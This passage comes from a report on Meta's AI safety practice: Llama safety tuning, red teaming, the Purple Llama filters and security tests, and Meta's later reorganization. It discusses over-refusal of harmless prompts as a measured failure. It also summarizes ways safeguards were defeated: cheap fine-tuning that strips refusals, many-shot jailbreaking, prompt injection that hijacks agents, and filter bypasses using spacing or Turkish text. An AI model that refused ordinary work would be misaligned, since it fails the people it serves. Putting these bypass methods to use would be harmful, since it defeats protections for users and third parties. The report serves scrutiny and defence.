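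Context distillation led to more refusals on harmless prompts. Even on hostile prompts, it could make a good answer vague because the model overemphasized generic warnings. The team therefore used the technique only on hostile prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

Meta also asked people to try to get unsafe answers from the model, a practice known as red teaming. More than 350 people took part over several months, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights and creative writing. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by the average number of unsafe answers a tester got per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the version with 7 billion parameters. On average, each new candidate model rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds.

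The improvement is substantial, but it partly reflects who did the testing. Data from each round went back into training, so most of the attacks a tester had used a month earlier would no longer work. The red team also judged only answers in English, although some of its prompts were in other languages.

### What Llama 2's tuning achieved, and its price

On a standard test of toxic language, the largest Llama 2 model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time before tuning and 0.01% afterwards. Meta also had people rate answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, and the tuned version, Llama 2-Chat, broke the safety guidelines about as often as ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues cautioned that the content standards used for these ratings probably favoured their model.

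*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that Meta ran all the evaluations in its own paper with a safety prompt in place, in addition to the training. The published results are therefore for the tuned model with a prompt that a developer could delete.

To measure how safety tuning affected helpfulness, Meta trained six versions of the model with the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples and between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. Safety scores rose sharply with more safety data, while average helpfulness stayed level. But the scores came from Meta's own reward models, and staff who talked to the more heavily tuned versions noticed that they had become overcautious. Meta then counted false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests. The rate was about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a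 request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Meta concedes in the paper that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far".

### Llama 3: counting both kinds of mistake

Meta tuned Llama 3 for safety using two main measures, the violation rate and the false refusal rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines the violation rate as how often the model's answers break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate as how often it wrongly refuses a harmless prompt. Either rate is easy to improve alone. For example, a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%.

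Meta measured both on its own collections of more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. Part of the difficulty is writing prompts that a good model should answer but an overly cautious one will refuse. Meta's example is a user who wants to know how to "steal the spotlight" from a best friend who always acts like the main character. Meta called these borderline prompts and used them in training as well as testing, so that the model was trained on hostile requests alongside innocent ones that resembled them.

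Meta changed some of the Llama 2 recipe. It now filtered sites with unsafe content out of the pre-training text. It also replaced the final reinforcement learning step with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Much of the safety data came from outside vendors. Meta found this data prone to errors, especially where a policy was subtle, and built AI tools to help check it. It concluded that the quality of the examples mattered more than the number.

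*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests why. It trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on different kinds of safety examples. On one test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model answered 48% after training on 256 examples that contained only a statement of refusal, but 16% after training on 2,048. It had complied with only about 3% of harmful prompts at the start, so there was little room for improvement. Examples that gave only the reason for refusing caused far fewer needless refusals. With 1,024 of them, the model still answered 71% of the harmless prompts and complied with no more than 3% of the harmful ones.

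The right amount of safety data also depends on the size of the model. Meta compared different mixtures and found that the 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety examples than the 70B model to become about as safe, so it used a different mixture for each size. The smaller model, which people can run on a laptop, lost more helpfulness for the same level of safety because it was worse at telling hostile prompts from borderline ones.

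The results were good, as far as outsiders can tell:

- By itself, the largest Llama 3 model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model, and a higher false refusal rate.
- With Llama Guard, Meta's separate safety filter, it was at least as safe as two competing commercial systems in every language Meta supported.
- Meta also tested long prompts packed with examples of bad behaviour, a known way of wearing down a model's refusals. Extra training "effectively" neutralized attacks with as many as 256 such examples, at little cost in helpfulness.

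Meta did not name the competitors, and it acknowledged that nobody outside the company could reproduce the numbers because the prompts were internal. The results show that Llama 3 made a reasonable trade-off between the two kinds of mistake on Meta's own tests, but they don't show how it would have done on tests written by others.

Meta said more about weaknesses. It reported that safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, so each language needed its own data. The red team got more harmful answers from long conversations than from single questions, and mixing languages in a conversation also produced more of them. Once a model had begun to produce harmful text, it tended to continue.

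### Llama 4: fewer refusals and fewer details

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that launched the next generation, gives refusal figures only for politics. Llama 4 refused less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The share of cases in which the model refused one side of an argument but not the other fell below 1%. Llama 4 also gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as its predecessor, and about as often as Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

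Meta presented this as progress against a left-leaning bias in language models. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* objected that research on AI bias has mainly shown discrimination by race, gender and nationality, which is a fair complaint about emphasis. The figures are also of little use for judging safety. A model that discusses abortion or gun control more readily has probably improved, but it may be no better, or even worse, at refusing to help with a poisoning.

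Meta said little on that subject. It said it had used "the right level of safety data at each stage" of post-training. It also described a new automated tester, GOAT, which imitates a moderately skilled attacker over a whole conversation and frees human testers to look for newer problems. In the model card, a summary of the model's properties and limits published alongside it, Meta adds that it used the red team's findings in the safety-tuning data. According to extracts reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, Meta gave special attention to weapons of mass destruction, child safety and cyberattacks.

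| | Llama 2 paper | Llama 3 paper | Llama 4 launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of safety data | Up to about 100,000 examples beside 900,000 for helpfulness | A larger share for smaller models | "The right level" |
| Harmful answers | Violation rates against named competitors | Violation rates against anonymous competitors | No rates |
| Needless refusals | About 0.05% on ordinary prompts, many more on borderline ones | False refusal rates against anonymous competitors | Political and social topics only |
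| Red team | More than 350 people, with successes per hour | Areas of expertise | Methods |

The missing information matters more than usual because Meta had rebuilt its post-training. It had found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could "over-constrain" a model and make it worse at reasoning, coding and mathematics, so it kept both light and relied more on reinforcement learning. It discarded more than half of the supervised examples as too easy. For Behemoth, the giant model that helped to train the others, it discarded 95%.

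Meta had used supervised examples and DPO to teach Llama 3 when to refuse requests. Perhaps the team kept the safety examples when it cut others, or made up for their loss during reinforcement learning. Published violation rates would have shown whether the new method was as safe as the old one, and Meta had already measured such rates for Llama 3.

Meta also left some of the remaining adjustments to developers. On its page *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it recommends that they use a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. For Llama 3, Meta had written guidelines on the tone of refusals and trained the model to follow them.

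### The people who did the tuning

The Llama 2 paper's title page gives the authors' affiliation as "GenAI, Meta", and the acknowledgements thank Ahmad Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri as the "GenAI executive team", so by publication the model and its safety tuning belonged to GenAI, the product group. The acknowledgements also thank four members of the original LLaMA team for helping start the work and name Joelle Pineau, FAIR's head, among the early reviewers, which is consistent with the project having changed hands midway.

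It is harder to tell who was in charge of safety. The paper sorts its authors by role, with 13 people in two leadership categories and the rest as core contributors or contributors. None of the categories is for safety. Meta names 21 organizers of its internal red team, four of whom (Dan Bikel, Cristian Canton Ferrer, Pushkar Mishra and Rashi Rungta) were also authors, all in the lowest category, contributors. The paper thanks Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI, among people who provided "helpful product and technical organization support". Someone listed as a contributor may still be a senior manager, but the paper doesn't identify a safety leader with standing equal to that of the people who ran training.

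The Llama 3 paper credits "Llama Team, AI @ Meta" as its author and lists the contributors in an appendix. In the safety chapter, Meta gives the red team's areas of expertise as cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and "integrity", Meta's word for work against abuse on its platforms. Some of these people may well have come from the Responsible AI team, most of whose members had moved to GenAI eight months before the paper, but Meta doesn't mention this. The Llama 4 post thanks more than 30 outside companies and projects but names no employees.

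These documents are clearer about where safety tuning happened. It was part of the model builders' own training process, and they never handed a finished model to another group to be made safe. Supervised training included safe examples alongside recipes and poems. For Llama 2, the safety reward model supplied part of the same reward that made the model helpful, and for Llama 3 the team adjusted safety and helpfulness data in one mixture.

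That position gave the tuning staff direct control over the model's behaviour. After a bad red-team result, they could write new examples and retrain the model, or raise the 0.15 threshold.

But each of these changes also affected how helpful the model was, so the people responsible for the whole model had an interest in the outcome and presumably made the final decision. As far as the published accounts show, a tuning engineer who was overruled on the mixture had no separate power to stop the launch. Neither paper's safety chapter sets a violation rate above which Meta would have withheld the model. Meta did delay the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it lacked time to red-team it sufficiently, but it didn't say who made that decision.

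### Removing the safety tuning

A more basic objection to all this work is that anyone with the weights can undo it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat that Meta had released to comply with harmful requests, using one GPU and less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks, and it kept its abilities on two tests of general performance.

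The last finding matters because careless retraining can damage a model's abilities along with its refusals, and an incoherent answer to a harmful request is useless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that fine-tuned models should be tested for both together. Lermen and colleagues had already done this, and their retrained Llama 2 remained competent.

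Llama 3's safety tuning was no harder to remove. In *Badllama 3* (2024), researchers removed it from the 8B model for less than 50 cents and from the 70B model for less than $2.50, in 45 minutes. They estimated that the computing time required had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. Anyone who has removed the tuning can also share the change as a small file, which others can use without the money or skill to do it themselves.

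These experiments came before Llama 4, but newer work gives little reason to expect a different result. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers software for testing what open models can do once their safeguards are removed. It cites earlier evidence that small changes to the retraining settings can defeat even safeguards meant to resist tampering. Meta's launch post for Llama 4 mentions no tamper-resistant safeguards.

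Meta's answer, so far as it has given one, is to share the responsibility with developers. Touvron and colleagues wrote that developers should do safety testing and tuning suited to their own applications before deploying Llama 2-Chat. The Llama 4 model card repeats this advice almost word for word, as a second extract from ConductAtlas shows. In NVIDIA's copy of the card, *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, Meta also makes developers responsible for safe use in languages beyond the supported ones and for any use with more than five images at a time. Microsoft's copy, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, adds that Meta's demonstration programs have its safety filters on by default. Meta's licence for Llama 2 came with an acceptable-use policy that forbids unlawful and other harmful uses.

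This division of labour makes sense when the developer is honest. A company that builds a homework helper knows its pupils better than Meta does, and should test for them. But anyone with the weights and a computer can be a developer, including people who remove the safety tuning on purpose, and they won't carry out the recommended tests. A licence gives Meta grounds to act against them if it can find them.

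Meta could argue more strongly that removing a model's refusals does little harm if the model adds little to what a search engine already provides. It has some evidence from a test of Llama 3, in which it gave pairs of people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with search and a library of scientific papers. Experts who scored the plans found no significant advantage for the pairs with the model, and Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of this kind.

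Meta doesn't report how many pairs took part, or whether the model they used still had its safety tuning. The second omission is more serious because, if Llama refused some of their questions, the experiment measured how much it helps people who accept a refusal, while a determined attacker would first retrain the model to remove the tuning. Lermen and colleagues had argued nine months earlier that any decision to release weights should take such retraining into account. A reassuring result for a 2024 model also doesn't carry over to stronger models.

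Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open shows that by October 2026 the company had accepted at least the premise of the objection. If that training only taught the model to refuse more firmly, the kind of retraining that worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3 would probably remove the new refusals along with the old ones.

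## Purple Llama: the filters and security tests shipped beside the models

Meta publishes several filters for people who run Llama on their own machines. Unlike safety tuning, which is part of the model, these filters work outside it. They belong to Purple Llama, a project Meta launched on December 7, 2023, about three weeks after it confirmed the break-up of its Responsible AI team. The project also includes security tests, which Meta runs on its own models and anyone can run on other models.

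### The launch in December 2023

The name Purple Llama comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and purple teaming combines the two. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) argues that generative AI needs both attack and defence. It also links the tests to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House that July, some of which concerned cybersecurity.

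Meta's main reason was as much commercial as protective. Llama had passed 100 million downloads, and the company wanted people to trust the developers building on it. In a second post, *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta promised to "level the playing field", meaning that a small firm with no safety staff could use the same kind of safeguards as a large one.

Purple Llama launched three weeks after Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, but work on it almost certainly began earlier. The first release included a filter trained on thousands of hand-labelled examples and a large set of security tests, which would have taken more than three weeks to build. Meta may still have timed the launch to distract people from the end of the team.

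### Llama Guard

Llama Guard, the first of the filters, is the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, retrained to label conversations (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It receives a list of hazards, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the hazards involved. The original list had six hazards: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

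In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The application passes the question to Llama Guard, which labels it safe because it fits none of the listed categories. The chatbot then recommends stealing a tiger from a zoo. The application sends Llama Guard the whole exchange to check the chatbot's reply, and Llama Guard returns "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. The developer's own program decides what to do next, such as withholding the answer. The program can also read the probability behind the label, which lets a cautious developer block anything with at least a 20% probability of being unsafe, or a more permissive one raise that threshold to 80%.

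For training data, the team took opening messages from conversations collected by the AI company Anthropic. A version of Llama answered the messages, sometimes helpfully and sometimes with a refusal, and Meta's in-house red team labelled the results. The final dataset had 13,997 examples, with a quarter kept for testing.

The team also trained the filter to follow whatever list of hazards it received. In some training examples, they deleted the violated hazard from the list and changed the conversation's label to "safe". If a developer removes criminal planning from the list, Llama Guard should therefore accept the zoo robbery. A website for crime writers might want this, but it also means that the filter's strictness depends on what the developer puts in the list.

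Inan and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that reaches 1 when a filter catches every unsafe text without any false alarms:

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation filter | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

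The first two rows favor Llama Guard, because Meta trained it on that list of hazards, while the other two filters were trained on different lists. On OpenAI's test set, where OpenAI's filter had the advantage, it and Llama Guard scored almost the same. All three did much worse on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots and wasn't used to train any of them. The ToxicChat results are probably a better guide to how the filters would perform in an outside developer's application.

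Some hazards also had very few examples. The whole collection contained 89 unsafe prompts about suicide and self-harm, so about 22 would have been in the test set. Inan and colleagues add that nearly all the training text was in English, and that instructions hidden in a conversation might mislead the filter.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) from Meta's security staff ran a tougher test, asking Llama 3 for help with cyberattacks while a later version of the filter, Llama Guard 3, was in place. The filter reduced the violation rate by 50.4% for the largest model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When it checked both questions and answers, it also blocked 10% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Checking only the answers reduced that to 2%.

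### CyberSecEval

The other part of the first release was CyberSecEval, a set of tests for the models themselves. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes how the tests measure how often a model writes insecure code and how often it agrees to help an attacker.

For the first question, they built the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for spotting 50 kinds of insecure coding practice. They ran it on open-source software and collected the lines it flagged. One might be a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. In the test, a model either continues the code from the ten lines before a flagged line or writes code from a description of the task. The detector then checks the model's code, and the score is the share of answers in which it finds nothing wrong.

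An automated detector found insecure code in about 30% of responses from seven Meta and OpenAI models. The models that were better at coding wrote insecure code more often, perhaps because they had learned more of the insecure practices in their training data. When Bhatt and colleagues checked the detector by hand, 96% of the code it flagged was insecure, but it found only 79% of the insecure code. If those rates held throughout the test, the models actually wrote insecure code about 36% of the time.

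For the second question, Meta's specialists in attacking computer systems wrote fragments of requests, such as "As a security analyst", and combined them with descriptions of attack techniques. A Llama model rewrote the combinations into 1,000 varied prompts. After a simpler program picked out the refusals, that Llama model and a second Meta model judged the answers. The tested models complied with 53% of the requests on average. In a manual check of 465 answers, 94% of those the method had marked as helpful to attackers were in fact helpful, and the method caught 84% of all the helpful answers.

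Code Llama, Meta's family of coding models, helped more often than Llama 2. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that it was better at the work and had possibly received "less safety conditioning". Meta's security engineers were thus publicly pointing to a possible gap in the company's model training.

Real security analysts also ask for sample attacks, so refusing these prompts isn't always right. According to Meta's page about the tools, *Llama Protections*, the second version added harmless prompts that look malicious, to count needless refusals. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) also has 500 prompts designed to make a model misuse a code interpreter, a tool that runs the code the model writes. It tests prompt injection too, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads. These attacks succeeded between 26% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

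Meta published the third version, which covered eight risks, on July 23, 2024, with the largest Llama 3 model. In one experiment, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts, tried to break into practice computers, first for an hour with a search engine and then for an hour with Llama 3 as well. They did not do statistically significantly better with the model. Wan and colleagues gave them an unmoderated version, so refusals can't explain the result. But results varied so much between people that the experiment could detect only large effects. Everyone also used the model in the second hour, when they were more practised and more tired.

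Outsiders have found problems with the tests themselves:

- Wan and colleagues acknowledge that two researchers, Glazunov and Brand, got up to 20 times better results on the second version by giving models tools and letting them work in several steps. Meta's scores had therefore greatly understated what the same models could do.
- Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a model's abilities reveal little unless one also asks which attackers would use it and how much damage they could do. In their own case study, models complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate, and the pair judged the risk moderate.
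- *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious prompts, notes that the first version gives no statistic for how far different raters agreed.

These criticisms mean that CyberSecEval can overstate or understate the danger. It can overstate it when a model complies with many harmful requests but gives poor help, and understate it when a model fails a hacking test but a real attacker would have better tools than the tester. CyberSecEval is more useful for comparing models tested in the same way than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

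### Code Shield and Prompt Guard

Code Shield, which Meta released with Llama 3 in 2024, checks code as a model produces it. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough in nine cases out of ten. Suspicious code goes through a second scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds. The developer can then block the code or show a warning.

Code Shield uses the same Insecure Code Detector as CyberSecEval, which makes one of Meta's claims hard to assess. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3 405B failed 31% of the tests in which it completed insecure code, and recommended Code Shield as the remedy. But if the same rules both filter the code and score the test, the filter will remove almost everything the test can detect. The more important figure is the share of insecure code that the detector misses, which is about a fifth. That estimate comes from hand-labelling in December 2023, and Meta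 repeated the same two percentages in July 2024 and April 2025.

Prompt Guard addresses an early complaint about the project. The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that Meta's materials mentioned prompt injection only once and confused it with attempts to get around content restrictions (Willison, 2023, *Announcing Purple Llama*). The difference matters to anyone whose assistant reads email, because a prompt injection may come from a stranger's message and work against the user, while a jailbreak is the user's own attempt to get the model to break its rules.

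In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a small classifier that labels text as a jailbreak, an injection or harmless. On real jailbreaks not seen in training, it caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of ordinary prompts. If a service got 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them jailbreaks, the filter would stop about 97 of the jailbreaks and 386 harmless messages. On injections it caught 71.4%, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Wan and colleagues advised developers to retrain it on their own data before using it.

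Within a week of the release, Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence found that changing a prompt's spacing and punctuation could bypass the filter, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024).

Prompt Guard 2 followed nine months later. It split up text differently, which was meant to address this weakness. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions on a new private test in English, allowing each to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The old filter caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one 97.5%. The improvement came partly from dropping the separate label for injections, which had caused too many false alarms. Without information about what the user wants, a filter can't tell an unwelcome instruction from a welcome one.

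### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall, released on April 29, 2025, combines Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield with AlignmentCheck, a new check for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by browsing, sending messages or running code). AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to check a record of the agent's reasoning and actions for whether they still match the user's request.

An agent planning a beach holiday might open a travel review in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another website. Prompt Guard may recognize the wording and discard the page. If it doesn't, the agent may start summarizing the user's conversations. That is unrelated to planning the holiday, so AlignmentCheck should stop the agent before it sends anything.

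Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the tools on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks with attacks, using recorded runs of ten models:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The combination stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked. The agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks, a loss that Chennabasappa and colleagues call "modest", though users might disagree. The attacks were nearly all of one type, and the test used recorded runs, so attackers could not adapt to the filter.

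People who could adapt their attacks did find ways past the filters. According to Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), the security team at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, got past LlamaFirewall, in part by writing in Turkish.

### The versions, and what happened after Muse

| Tool | First release | Latest version on Meta's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama Guard 4, April 2025 |
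| CyberSecEval | December 2023 | CyberSecEval 4, April 2025 |
| Code Shield | April 2024 | Part of LlamaFirewall, April 2025 |
| Prompt Guard | July 2024 | Prompt Guard 2, April 2025 |
| LlamaFirewall | April 2025 | April 2025 |

Llama Guard changed the most. Meta rebuilt it from each new generation of Llama, and the third version came in three sizes, one of which could process images. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) describes the fourth version as a cut-down Llama 4 Scout. The list of hazards that Llama Guard checks for has grown from six to 14, including false information about how to vote.

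CyberSecEval changed direction with its fourth version, which adds tests of how well AI systems can defend computers, according to Meta's release post. One test measures whether a model can repair a security flaw. Another, built with the security company CrowdStrike, measures whether a model can help analysts who watch a network for intruders. These tests are worthwhile, but a good score on them is a reason to use a model rather than a warning about it.

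The latest versions of these tools all date from April 2025, two months before Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August 2026, Meta's developer site listed the Muse models alongside Llama, but on its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page Meta still recommended the filter only for Llama 3 and Llama 4. Meta keeps the tools available and documented but shows no sign of still developing them. Developers who download an open Muse model can put Prompt Guard 2 in front of it, since the filter only needs text, but the filter will be older than the model.

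### Security engineers and model trainers

Two groups at Meta built these tools. The Llama Guard paper lists 11 authors, all affiliated with GenAI, the product group that trained Llama. One of them, Rashi Rungta, had also helped organize Llama 2's red team. The executive sponsors included Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran GenAI, and Esteban Arcaute, the director of Responsible AI.

CyberSecEval and LlamaFirewall came mostly from security engineers. Joshua Saxe is the contact for the first and third CyberSecEval papers and for LlamaFirewall, and several of his co-authors appear on all three. The papers don't list each author's unit, but their acknowledgments name whole teams, including Program Analysis, the Product Security Group and the Offensive Security Group. The model builders also helped. Louis Martin, a lead author of the Llama 2 paper, advised on running Code Llama, and three FAIR researchers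 helped create test data for LlamaFirewall.

The lists of teams also name the Responsible AI team in December 2023, just after Meta announced the team's break-up, and again in July 2024. A unit may have kept the name, but the second list differs from the first by only one entry, so it may have been copied. By April 2025 the name was gone, and the list included "GenAI Trust" instead.

The security teams' names suggest that they reported outside GenAI, though the papers don't give their reporting lines. If so, their managers had less at stake in Llama's launch date than Al-Dahle did, and the teams would have been more independent than the people who did the safety tuning. That independence would be of limited use unless the teams also had some influence over the release.

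### What the tools could change

No CyberSecEval score is known to have delayed, changed or stopped a Llama release. The first version tested models that Meta had already released. The third was part of Llama 3's development, so its results could have affected the release, and a bad score may have led to unreported retraining. Wan and colleagues published recommendations for the people who would run the model. They advised installing Prompt Guard if the model followed hidden instructions and Llama Guard if it helped attackers.

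The standard Wan and colleagues used would rarely have stopped a release anyway. They compared Llama 3 with models already available and concluded that it was unlikely to add to the phishing risk those models already posed. By that standard, a model becomes acceptable once somebody else has released an equally dangerous one. Even when Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23% at exploiting flaws in small programs, Wan and colleagues described the result as incremental progress.

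In testing, Llama 3 produced code that would attack the computer running it slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo did (1% of the time against 0.8%), so Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to recognize such code. With the filter on, the rate fell to zero on the test prompts. The security engineers could evidently influence what GenAI's filter was trained to detect.

Llama 4 is the clearest sign that the filters had little effect on Meta's release schedule. Meta released the model's weights on April 5, 2025. Llama Guard 4 appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on April 29, according to NVIDIA, and the paper introducing Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall has the same date. Developers could use older filters in the meantime, but Meta did not delay the model 24 days to release it with the filters designed for it.

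Anyone who downloads Llama can leave every filter off. Meta has more control over its own products, where it can run the filters, update them and watch for attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues write that LlamaFirewall is "utilized in production at Meta", but don't name a product.

### Help for developers, or work for them

The case for sharing the tools is strong where developers mean well. A company with five employees can use Llama Guard instead of labelling 14,000 conversations itself, which would be beyond its means. Outsiders can also use the tests to check Meta's claims, which they could not do for Llama 3's published refusal rates because the prompts were private. The project's terms, reproduced by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, let anyone use the tests freely but put the filter models under Llama's own licences. Within days of Prompt Guard's publication, someone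 found a flaw that might have gone unfixed for years in a secret filter.

But developers still have to write their own content rules, choose how strict the filter should be, retrain Prompt Guard for their application and watch for misuse. Meta warns them that no single filter suits everyone and encourages them to add others. This is sound advice, but it also means that when a chatbot built on Llama gives someone dangerous instructions, Meta can point to a safeguard that the developer did not install or installed badly.

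How fair this is depends on who is at risk. Wan and colleagues separate risks to developers and their users from risks to third parties, such as the victim of a phishing campaign. Developers can reasonably be expected to use the available protection against risks to themselves and their users. But when third parties are at risk, the person running the model may be the criminal, who will leave the filters off, so Wan and colleagues recommend Llama Guard for models on "benign" hosts.

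## Meta Superintelligence Labs: its units, the cuts to FAIR and the departures

Meta last updated its Llama filters in April 2025, the same month Alexandr Wang sent Mark Zuckerberg a long memo of advice. On their podcast in October 2026, Zuckerberg recalled the memo's first two principles. According to Witman, the first was that a lab needs few people as long as they are very good, and the second was to be willing to start from scratch.

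Zuckerberg may have simplified the memo in remembering it, but what Meta did next fits the two principles fairly well. It set up a small and very expensive lab, broke up the group that had built Llama 4, and then made cuts to the units around the new lab.

### June 2025: a new division and a new boss

Meta recruited Wang by investing in his company, Scale AI, paying $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake, as Kahn reports. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer at 28. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) listed among the risks that Wang would be in charge of computer scientists without being one himself.

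Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a June 30 memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. The division took in "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", along with a new lab for the next generation of models. "Foundations" meant AGI Foundations, the unit Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had formed for Llama a month earlier. Wang would lead MSL in partnership with Nat Friedman, an investor who had run the code-sharing site GitHub and would take charge of AI products. Zuckerberg also listed 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

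The reporting lines changed less than the new name suggests. FAIR, the Llama team and the AI products team had all reported to a single executive, Cox. Zuckerberg put Wang in that role instead and brought the AI units directly under himself, according to McKay's *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*.

But Cox and Wang had different jobs. Cox was responsible for Meta's products in general, so a safety specialist who wanted to hold back a model could have told him that a scandal would hurt Facebook or Instagram. Wang came to Meta because Llama 4 had disappointed, and his task was to produce a better model. He might listen to the same argument, but his job gave him less reason to be persuaded by it.

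In June, Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and that Meta was committed to building out these models, which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. The new lab would work "in parallel" and try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta therefore had two model-building teams again for seven weeks, as FAIR had in 2022, when its two teams fought over chips.

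Zuckerberg's memo doesn't mention safety. He listed the programming tools that one recruit had worked on during an earlier spell at Meta, but he introduced nobody as a safety specialist. This doesn't mean that nobody was working on safety, since he was announcing a recruiting success, and three of the 11 newcomers had experience in post-training, which includes safety tuning. The memo is better evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted the division to focus on first.

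### August 2025: four units

On August 19, Wang sent staff a memo dividing MSL into four units. He wrote that superintelligence was coming and that Meta needed to organize around "research, product and infra", according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, which relays Bloomberg's report.

| Unit | Task | Head | Job cuts in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
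| TBD Lab (for "to be determined") | Training the largest models | Alexandr Wang | No |
| FAIR | Research, some of it for TBD Lab's models | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun for long-term research | Yes |
| Products and Applied Research | Putting the models into Meta's products | Nat Friedman | Yes |
| MSL Infra | Chips, data centres and the systems that run on them | Aparna Ramani | Yes |

*Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) notes that Business Insider published the memo and that Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm the text. Journalists who worked from the memo agree on the four units but differ on the new role of Amir Frenkel, a former co-head of AGI Foundations. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again* (Glover, 2025) reports that he is helping to lead MSL Infra, while *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts* (Chang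 and Wang) reports that he is moving to "strategic projects" under Alexandr Wang.

They also differ over Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT who had become MSL's chief scientist. Goldman writes that Zhao would report to Wang. Glover observes that Zhao was the only senior figure Wang did not mention as reporting to him. The difference would matter if Zhao could take a disagreement with Wang straight to Zuckerberg. But an omission from a memo is weak evidence for a separate reporting line, and Goldman's version is more likely.

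In June Friedman led the division with Wang, and in August he began reporting to Wang.

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its other head, moved to strategic projects. Connor Hayes, the head of AI products under Cox, had already left to run Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Within three months of Cox's May reorganization, none of the three executives he had appointed still led the team he gave them.

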